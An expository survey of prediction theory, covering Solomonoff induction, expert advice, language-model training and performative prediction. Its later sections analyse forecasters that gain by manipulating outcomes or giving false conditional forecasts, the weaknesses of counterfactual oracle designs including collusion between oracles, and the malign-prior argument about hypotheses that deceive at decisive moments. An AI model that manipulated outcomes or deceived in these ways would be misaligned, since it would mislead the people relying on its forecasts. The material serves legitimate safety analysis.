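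Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that two common defences of the theory conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the predictions depend on the choice of machine by pointing out that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the predictor is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge with one another, so defenders cannot combine the two answers.

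The third sequence in the table shows how this can happen. By Sterkenburg's argument, both the predictor that looks one bit back and the context tree that looks two bits back count as approximations for suitable machines. On 1100 1100 …, the one-bit predictor keeps giving probabilities close to 1/2 however long the sequence runs, while the context tree's probabilities approach 0 and 1.

Neth considers the reply that approximations are only tools and the ideal remains a sound standard. This reply preserves convergence for the ideal priors, but people have to act on the approximations' predictions, which may never stop depending on the choice of machine.

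Solomonoff (2009) acknowledged that someone searching for regularities can never usefully estimate how close they are to finding the most important ones, but he called this incomputability "of a very benign kind" and said it does not prevent good prediction. He also considered the subjective choice of prior desirable, because it lets people use what they already know. This avoids Neth's dilemma, since someone who wants the prior to express personal knowledge does not need all priors to agree in the end, but it gives up the hope of a single objective standard.

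*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) responds to the incomputability of the Solomonoff prior by pointing out that computable functions can approximate it increasingly well. But this does not give a predictor with a fixed time limit the error bound for all computable sequences. A computable Bayes mixture has a bound for the hypotheses it includes. Adding hypotheses extends this guarantee, so Solomonoff induction indicates a direction for improvement, but not which hypotheses to add first.

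### Prediction with expert advice

Another approach assumes nothing about the sequence and compares the agent with an explicitly chosen, limited set of competitors. In *prediction with expert advice*, the agent sees the guesses of N experts before making its own. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules. The agent's regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best expert.

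A deterministic agent cannot guarantee small regret. Suppose one expert always guesses 0 and another always guesses 1. On the diagonal sequence against the agent, the agent is wrong n times in n steps, while the better expert is wrong at most n/2 times, so the agent's regret is at least n/2. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that only agents that guess at random can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than n.

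Random guessing can protect an agent that knows nothing about the probabilities of the sequence, although it never helps one that knows them. *PDE approach to the problem of online prediction with expert advice* (2017) describes a game in which the adversary knows the prediction algorithm but not its random guesses. The adversary can always choose the bit that the agent is less likely to guess, but an agent that tosses a fair coin is still right half the time. An adversary that saw each guess first could make the agent wrong at every step, but it would no longer be a passive environment.

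A standard strategy gives each expert a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's number of errors so far and η is a positive constant. The agent picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies that expert's guess. The agent's probability of error at step t, qₜ, is then the share of the total weight held by experts that are wrong at that step.

To bound the regret, consider the total weight W, which starts at N. Each step multiplies W by 1 − qₜ + qₜe^(−η), and a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the logarithm of this factor is at most −ηqₜ + η²/8. After n steps, ln W is therefore at most ln N − ηE + nη²/8, where E is the agent's expected number of errors. If the best expert has made L* errors, W is at least e^(−ηL*), because this expert's weight is part of the total. Combining the two gives

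E ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + nη/8

The choice η = √(8 ln N / n) makes the bound as small as possible:

E − L* ≤ √((n/2) ln N)

| Guesses | Most expected regret, 100 experts | Most expected regret, 1,000,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 263 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,517 | 2,628 |

Regret per guess goes to zero on every sequence, and multiplying the number of experts by ten thousand less than doubles the bound. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) gives a matching lower bound. When n and N are both large, no strategy can guarantee a noticeably smaller expected regret, even if the environment fixes the whole sequence in advance.

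Coin tosses show why some regret of order √n is unavoidable. Every agent makes n/2 errors on average over n fair tosses. The better of the two constant experts, one always predicting heads and the other tails, makes fewer on average because heads and tails rarely come up equally often. Over 10,000 tosses, the difference averages about 40 errors.

The agent's actual regret also depends on its own random choices. As *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* explains, a bound on expected regret needs an additional term to cover bad luck. For 10,000 guesses on a fixed sequence, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of making over 152 more errors than expected.

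The guarantee is better if some expert makes few errors. If the best expert makes at most k errors, the lowest expected number of errors an agent can guarantee is k plus a term of order √(k log N) + log N, according to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*. Hutter's loss bound for the Solomonoff predictor has a similar form, with K(μ) in place of log N, but it compares the predictor with an agent that knows the true distribution.

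An expert bound does not guarantee that the agent will predict well. If each bit of the sequence is the one to which the randomised agent gives the lower probability, the agent's expected number of errors over 10,000 steps is at least 5,000. With 100 experts, its regret is at most 152, so every expert must make at least 4,848 errors. The sequence is computable if the experts' guesses are. A program that runs a copy of the agent and its experts can then predict every bit, but no such program is among the experts.

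Even a simple change partway through a sequence can make comparison with the two constant experts uninformative. Panigrahy and Popat (2013), in *Optimal amortized regret in every interval*, point out that small regret over a whole sequence does not guarantee small regret within each part of it. On 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones, both experts make 1,000 errors, so an agent can have no regret and still be wrong half the time. They designed a randomised algorithm whose regret on an interval of length x is on the order of √x, in an amortised sense, for any division of the sequence into intervals. They estimated the constant factor at about 2.1 for sequences of up to 2,000 bits.

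One can also add experts that switch once from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. For 2,000 bits, about 4,000 experts cover every possible switching point, and one of them predicts this sequence perfectly. The general bound then limits the expected number of errors to 91. If the list instead has an expert for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings, one expert is always perfect, but the bound rises to about 0.59n, which is worse than the n/2 errors expected from tossing a fair coin.

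## Neural networks trained to predict the next symbol

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text it learns from already exists, so its predictions cannot change what comes next, and training is prediction in a passive environment. The network has a large number of adjustable *parameters* rather than a list of hypotheses, and training changes the parameters in small steps to improve the predictions.

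### Why log-loss training needs no exploration

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. If the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the expected log loss is lowest when the network assigns 1 a probability of exactly 0.7. Rewarding only correct guesses would instead teach the network to guess 1 every time.

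The training text contains the true token at every step, so one can calculate the loss of any prediction, including those the network did not make. One can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and adjust all the parameters to reduce it. The network then receives the true token as input, whatever it predicted, so a bad prediction does not make the next one worse.

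Training a network to predict the next token can still be written as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a one-step episode in which the network draws a guess a from its own probabilities π. A *policy gradient* method makes each guess more probable in proportion to its reward. Wu and colleagues show that this method's average update equals the log-loss update if the reward is 1/π(a) when a is the true token and 0 otherwise.

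Suppose the network gives the true token a probability of 0.01. A guess sampled from the network's probabilities is right once in a hundred times on average, and then earns a reward of 100. Log-loss training applies the average update directly, without sampling guesses. If a right guess earned a reward of only 1, the average update would be a hundred times smaller, so the network would learn most slowly from the tokens to which it gave the lowest probability.

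### Training on random programs

A network trained on many different sources can learn to infer which source produced its input. For example, the training data might consist of 1,200 series of tosses, 400 from each of the three coins in the first example of a Bayes mixture (one with two tails, one fair and one with two heads). About 500 of the series begin with two heads, 400 from the two-headed coin and 100 from the fair one. Of these, about 450 continue with a third head. After two heads, the forecast with the lowest log loss therefore gives a third head probability 9/10, the same as the mixture's forecast. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new coin only through the tosses in its input.

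In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated training data with random programs instead of the coins. Running a universal machine on random bits draws a sample from Solomonoff's M, so samples are easy to get even though no program can compute M. A network that matched the frequencies in unlimited data of this kind would make the same forecasts as the Solomonoff predictor.

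In practice, one has to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies approach M as these limits and the number of samples grow. If training ignores the steps after a program's output ends, the network learns the normalised version of M. They also prove that sampling may favour some programs over others. The result is then M for another universal machine, as long as the sampling rule is computable, gives every finite string of program bits a positive probability and gives every infinite program probability zero. Favouring some programs is useful because few random programs print anything interesting. A better sampling rule raised the share that do by a factor of 137.

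The convergence proof also assumes that the network can represent the distribution and that training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, so they tested five kinds of network in three sizes. These included Transformers, which predict from all the symbols in a fixed window, and LSTMs, which update a fixed-size memory after each symbol. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

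| Source of the sequences | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix trees | Context tree weighting, which is optimal here | The largest Transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | Correct answers | The largest Transformer does best |
| Random programs, run for up to 1,000 steps | Code length based on the program behind each sequence | All the networks do better |

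The result for suffix trees is the most informative because the best possible predictor is known and the networks matched it. They had learned to average over a very large set of hypotheses. For random programs, the benchmark is only a loose upper bound on the Solomonoff predictor's loss, so a network can beat it and still predict much worse than the Solomonoff predictor.

Networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on the other two sources, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while the LSTMs did better. The Solomonoff predictor's error bound holds for sequences of any length.

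### What a small training error can hide

Trained networks only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the gap by η, the extra log loss of the network in bits, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. For a source with weight w in the mixture, they prove that the network's total expected squared error is at most about

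1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

Here the squared errors are summed over all possible next symbols. For the exact mixture, the limit is 0.69 · log₂(1/w).

| Weight of the true source | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for a network with η = 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 3.5 | 41 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 1,134 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | 1.15 million |

With weights based on program length, the limit grows like 2^K(μ), as AIXI's does with a horizon of one. Li and Teng show that the term η/w is unavoidable. Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 1/1,000. A network could copy the mixture everywhere else but, after this opening, assign probability 1/2 to each of the next 1,000 bits. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per symbol and affects one training sequence in a thousand, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 1 bit. But if a deterministic source produces this opening, the network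 predicts the next 1,000 bits no better than chance.

Averaged over all sources with their training weights, the extra error is only of order η. A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail badly on rare sources. Li and Teng also show that if no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the error is of order log C + Cη. For example, if a family of tasks makes up 1 per cent of the training data and all of the test, C is 100. Raising its share of the training data to 10 per cent reduces C to 10. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic data for important but rare tasks.

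### Why a network generalises at all

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a 17-symbol alphabet, which allows about 10³¹⁵ strings of 256 symbols, and trained each network on 64 million sequences. Nearly every test sequence soon leads to a history that never occurred in training, where the training loss does not constrain the forecast. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) conclude in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the networks' success on new sequences cannot come from the synthetic data alone. The architecture and the training method must already favour some continuations over others.

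They illustrate the problem with a function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one in nineteen of them. The data therefore do not favour f(0) = 0, which most people would guess, over any other value unless one prefers some functions to others.

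Past experience cannot supply the original preference, because after any series of solved problems, every possible next function is still equally common among the ways the series could continue. Ebtekar and colleagues extend this to evolution. Suppose each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

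Solomonoff's answer is to prefer short programs, but program length depends on the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues add a second input, q, which holds all the information the learner already has, such as the contents of its disks and a copy of the web. Programs may read from q, so a long text stored there has a short program. Let M^q be the Solomonoff predictor for this machine. They prove that for every data string x and every rival predictor with program p,

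log loss of M^q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

where I(p : x) is the reduction in log loss on x if the universal predictor may read p as well as q. The proof follows from dominance. A universal predictor that can read p loses at most a constant to the rival, and I(p : x) is by definition the difference that reading p makes.

A rival can therefore do much better only if its program contains information about the data that q lacks, for example because someone copied the test answers into it. The older bound used the length of the rival's program. If that program includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound rises by about a million bits, while I(p : x) hardly changes.

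The theorem assumes nothing about where x comes from, but it does not guarantee that M^q will predict well. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and claim only that no realistic alternative can predict substantially better. They use the same reasoning against Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that learning succeeds because real data and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that an argument from past success assumes what it should explain, and they ask what the complexity is relative to. Their own answer, q, covers only languages and machines the learner already has. A learner that starts with nothing still depends on the choice of machine, through the constant.

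A more serious difficulty is that M^q is incomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal argument applies to any computable substitute. Whether real networks resemble M^q is therefore an empirical question, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. They cite Gon Buzaglo and colleagues, who found that a wide network with randomly set parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. Nobody has shown that this bias extends to short programs in general.

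### Reasoning before the guess

An ordinary language model in training predicts the next token immediately. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write out a chain of reasoning before it guesses how the text continues. The model receives a reward of 1 if its guess matches the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. It makes eight attempts at each position, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight.

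The text is still fixed, so no reasoning can change the true token. But each token of the reasoning is an action that affects the tokens after it and, eventually, the guess. The true token is enough to compute the reward for every possible guess, but the model must generate a different chain of reasoning to find out which guess it would have led to. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible chains of ten tokens, so an exact sum over all of them is impossible and the model has to explore by sampling.

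Planning also matters again, because the early words of a chain of thought earn no reward by themselves. For example, a model can find the parity of 50 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) by writing "odd" or "even" after each bit and updating the word whenever it reads a 1. Only the last word gives the answer, so the earlier ones earn no reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that a Transformer predicted this parity better after next-token training followed by reinforcement learning than after next-token training alone, and that its outputs grew longer during reinforcement learning.

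A reward for the answer does not show which steps were right. If the model makes two mistakes in its tally, they cancel out and it still earns the full reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the basic method multiplies one reward by the gradient for the whole text, so useful and useless tokens receive the same credit. Working out which actions contributed to the reward is called *credit assignment*. This problem does not arise in log-loss training, where each forecast has its own loss.

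### Gains from reinforcement

Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and selected positions where a smaller model was uncertain about the next token. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on 200 held-out problems, by token difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
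|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, immediate guess | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, guess after reasoning | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Trained model, guess after reasoning | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Reasoning made the model's predictions far worse before training. After training, it made them three to four points better than an immediate guess, but the model had to write a long text for every token. The model also improved on two sets of exam questions, from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1 to 39.0 per cent on SuperGPQA.

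A reward of 0 or 1 gives no information if all eight attempts fail. With a 1.41 per cent chance of success on each attempt, this would happen 89 per cent of the time. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this by rewarding the reasoning for any improvement in the forecast:

reward = ln p(xₜ | text so far, reasoning) − ln p′(xₜ | text so far)

Here p′ is the forecast, without reasoning, of a slowly updated copy of the model. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.1, the reward is 1.39 when reasoning raises that probability to 0.4 and −0.69 when reasoning lowers it to 0.05. The average reward equals the reduction in log loss, measured with natural logarithms. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not use the ordinary next-token loss in this phase, and updated the model only by adjusting the probabilities of the words in its reasoning. They applied the reward to one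 random token per document.

The method works on any text, including web pages. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared average scores on mathematics and science tests, both before and after the same further training on worked examples and problems with checkable answers.

| Model | Training | Score before further training | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Original model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
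| 1.7 billion parameters | More next-token training | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| 12 billion parameters | Next-token training only | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| 12 billion parameters | RLP in the last phase | 61.32 | 68.09 |

For the larger model, the later training shrinks the advantage from 18.5 points to 2.8, so that training would have produced most of the gain anyway. Extra computation does not explain the gain in the smaller model. In another comparison, RLP on 170 million tokens scored 43.36, while next-token training on 6 billion tokens, which used the same computation, scored 38.04. In a test with equal computation, RLP also scored higher than Dong and colleagues' method, 42.86 against 35.68. RLP gives every word in a chain of reasoning the same reward, so the reward does not separate good steps from bad ones.

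*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that pass their internal state through the same layers up to four times before guessing the next token, instead of writing their reasoning down. The reward for each pass is the log-probability of the true token at that point, minus that of a slowly updated copy of the model, with a penalty for taking more passes than the copy. Exploration comes from random noise in the internal state. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.35 to 37.24 per cent when the model could stop early, and the average number of passes on them fell from 3.51 to 2.28. In a model about half that size, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

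*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues that rewards based on the next token are only a proxy for better reasoning, because a text can usually continue in several valid ways. For instance, "examples", "steps" and "methods" could all follow "we can go over some", but an exact-match reward accepts only the word in the text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' reward is less strict, because reasoning that makes all three words more likely still receives some reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole sentence instead of the next token, but the model first needs some training in following instructions.

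Ordinary next-token training also affects how well a model explores later, because it determines which chains of reasoning the model is likely to try. Wu and colleagues tested this effect by changing the reward for the true token from 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives that token, to (1/π) raised to the power (1 − π)^β. At π = 0.5, the reward is 2 for β = 0, which is ordinary log loss, and about 2.28 for β = −0.25, which concentrates the probabilities more. They trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters this way on 600 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics problems. The models with more concentrated probabilities did better, although one might expect more varied guesses to help.

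## When the prediction changes what happens

People often act on the forecasts they read. A newspaper that warns of a bank run can cause one, and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers to other roads. In such cases, the agent faces an active environment even though it only makes predictions.

### A false forecast with a smaller error

Suppose an agent announces a probability q for some event, and the announcement makes the event happen with probability

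p = 0.1 + 0.8q

The agent's loss is the squared error, (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected loss has two parts:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p. In a passive environment, the agent can reduce only the first part, so it should announce the true probability. When the forecast changes what happens, it affects both parts.

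| Announced q | Resulting p | Inaccuracy (q − p)² | Uncertainty p(1 − p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The forecast q = 0.5 is the only one that still matches the true probability after it is announced, and it has the largest expected error. An agent rewarded for accuracy does best by announcing 0 or 1, although neither matches the true probability. Log loss penalizes certainty more heavily, but the agent can still reduce its expected loss from 1 bit at q = 0.5 to about 0.66 bits by announcing 0.96, which makes the true probability 0.87.

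The forum post *underspecification of oracle ai* warns that a widely trusted system scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable. For example, it could announce that share prices will rise, leading its readers to buy shares and push prices up.

### Stable forecasts

An agent that ignores its own influence instead adjusts its forecast to match the frequency it observes. If it announces 0.9, the event happens 82 per cent of the time. If it then announces 0.82, the frequency falls to 75.6 per cent. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the agent approaches the forecast that matches the event's frequency but has the largest expected error.

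In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of such feedback, called *performative prediction*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brings about leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it would itself bring about. In the example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, the response has a slope of 0.8, below the limit of 1.

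If people's responses change abruptly with the forecast, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that randomising solves this problem however people respond. The method is to run any learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then pick one of its T models at random for each forecast. On the data this mixture produces, no single model would improve on the mixture's average loss by more than the regret divided by T. In the example, an algorithm that forecasts the average of past outcomes soon produces forecasts just above and just below 1/2. Finding a single stable model can be computationally hard even when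 one exists.

The same feedback can affect the neural networks of the previous section when their output becomes training data for later networks. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports a proof that retraining generative models still converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

The Solomonoff predictor's error bound does not apply to the event in the example. The true probability depends on the predictor's own forecast, which no program can compute, so the true distribution is not among the predictor's hypotheses. If the hypotheses may use a reflective oracle, the true distribution is among them, and the total expected squared inaccuracy is finite. The inaccuracy q − p = 0.2(q − 0.5) must therefore shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to 0.5. The predictor with the oracle accounts for its influence but does not exploit it, because no part of the mixture selects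 forecasts for their consequences.

### What scoring rules can and cannot do

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast has the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Squared error and log loss are proper. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

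In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for every scoring rule that strictly favours honesty when forecasts don't affect outcomes, there are events with exactly one self-consistent forecast where a false forecast scores better. They also showed that if the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

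With two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the slope of the response. For the event above, the limit is 0.4 and the actual difference is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random responses with five outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities.

With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a scoring rule can make this inaccuracy as small as one likes. However, the penalty for the same mistake must then be exponentially larger near some probabilities than near others. Under such a rule, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

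An event can also have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability of q, the run happens with probability

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it, so the probability of a run may depend on the first forecast. An AI that minimises its expected squared error instead forecasts a run with probability 1, which makes one happen about 95 per cent of the time. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, but a forecast of 0.1 would have reduced the chance of a run to 10 per cent.

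### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the agent can give a separate forecast for each decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing if the announced probability of many infections is above 1/2, and distancing prevents the infections. Any single probability the agent announces is then wrong, because a high one leads to distancing and a low one allows the infections. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

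This makes a correct forecast possible, but the agent may still prefer a false one, because only the forecast for the chosen action is tested. Suppose one project succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a manager picks the one with the higher forecast. If the agent reports both probabilities honestly, the manager picks the first project and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the agent instead reports 0.2 for the first and stays honest about the second, the manager picks the second and the expected error falls to 0.19. The manager ends up with the worse project, and nobody discovers that the forecast of 0.2 was false because the first project is never tried.

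Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and suggest either rewarding the agent according to how well the decision turns out or scoring only the inaccuracy (q − p)² and leaving out the uncertainty. The scorer doesn't know p, but can estimate (q − p)² without bias from two or more outcomes that follow the same forecast and decision. Under this second rule, the best forecast for the event at the start of this section is 0.5. When several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank example, they all score equally well, so the rule doesn't make the agent avoid a panic.

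### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to make the environment passive whenever the predictor can earn a reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an *oracle*, an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions. Occasionally, a random event called an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

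Every reward therefore comes from a round in which nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states the condition for a sequence predictor:

P(next symbol | history, erasure, forecast q) = P(next symbol | history, erasure, forecast q′)

for any two forecasts q and q′. This is the definition of a passive environment, applied only to rounds with an erasure. A proper scoring rule then rewards honesty again. The oracle must also have a horizon of one round. A forecast that people read can still affect later rounds, so an oracle with a longer horizon might use it to make later outcomes easier to predict.

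The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Suppose the event from the first example has a probability of 0.2 when there is no announcement. The oracle announces 0.2, which raises the probability to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, a company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error went to zero in rounds where the forecast was erased, but not in rounds where it was published. Even a network that always forecast the original profit exactly would have an average squared error of about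 19 in the published rounds.

This difference can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. It describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the system's planning model, so every real answer can be shown. The quality of the answers then depends on how well that model describes a world without those answers.

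Armstrong and O'Rourke's design has several limits:

- The oracle learns only from erasures. If these happen once in a hundred rounds, it needs a hundred questions on average for each piece of feedback.
- Someone has to be able to check the answer without having read it. An oracle can say whether a medical treatment works only if people will test the treatment after an erasure.
- After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle would otherwise predict a world in which they act on the second one's answer.

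The last problem can arise even if nobody repeats a question on purpose. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups that each use such an oracle to predict the stock market. When an erasure hides one oracle's forecast, traders still read the others. The oracles could then learn from one another's influence to make manipulative predictions, unless all the groups hide their forecasts at the same time.

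Dai describes the design as a form of supervised learning in which training examples are selected at random after the system has answered, much like training a language model on existing text. But Dai also lists dangers that the design does not remove. For example, the oracle may believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at some point, and may give answers that suit those operators. An erasure does not prevent this, because the oracle expects these answers to earn the reward.

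### Reasoners inside the mixture

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that Solomonoff's mixture has a danger of this kind built in. In his term, the universal prior may be *malign*. Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Its main steps are as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws can have complicated consequences.
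2. Intelligent beings may develop in some of these universes. They have as much time to think as they need, because the weight of a program depends on its length and not on its running time.
3. Some of them may want to influence other worlds, and may realise that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior.
4. They work out what data those people would give the predictor, and write the same data somewhere in their own universe. A program that simulates their universe and prints what they write is then one of the hypotheses in the mixture.
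5. They copy the true sequence until an important decision depends on the next prediction. Then they write whatever serves their aims.

Such a program may be shorter than the true hypothesis and so have more weight. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the data appear. The other program also has to specify laws and a location, but the beings can choose a location that is easy to describe. They can also concentrate on data that matter for decisions, so the program doesn't have to pick out these data from everything else in our universe.

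Suppose the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and the beings' program is 990 bits long. Both predict the data perfectly until the important decision, so the beings' program keeps 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the true hypothesis. If they are the only hypotheses left, the predictor gives the false bit a probability of 99.9 per cent. The next observation refutes the beings' program. The mistake is compatible with Solomonoff's error bound, which allows up to 1,000 errors. In a prediction task, the predictor loses one point for the error, but if people have acted on the prediction, the damage may be permanent.

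*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which a prediction's effect on events could matter. People ask a universal predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that they can use the results immediately. They may follow the advice in a false prediction long before the year is over.

Cole Wyeth long thought that this was no attack. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives significant weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation whose operators will interfere, perhaps people should take that possibility seriously too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he reports that he has partly changed his mind. A comment on his post suggests that the problem has more to do with decisions than with beliefs. The operators have a reason to interfere only if people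 would act on the result, so a firm policy of ignoring them would remove that reason. But a reply points out that a decision theory needs a model of the situation. If that model comes from the universal prior, the problem returns.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside one program have less computing power than someone who can evaluate the whole mixture, yet they must understand the mixture well enough to control its predictions. The argument therefore works only if manipulating the prior takes less computing power than using it. Someone who replied to the post agrees that a malign hypothesis must use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but considers such gaps very common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. This makes the scenario possible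 but doesn't show how likely it is. The beings must still predict the relevant data, and the argument depends on comparing the lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

Different groups of beings may also want different outcomes, so their effects may partly cancel. That would make the predictor harder to control, but would not make it accurate. In a 2024 post in the collection *malign prior arguments*, David Matolcsi argued that Christiano's argument is a special case of a simpler one. Dai's worry about simulations likewise applies to any predictor that can form such beliefs, including a neural network that does not use Solomonoff's mixture.

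### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI allows for environments that respond to its predictions, but it treats its policy, the way it chooses actions, as outside the world. This treatment is a poor description of situations where others can predict the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on their actions.

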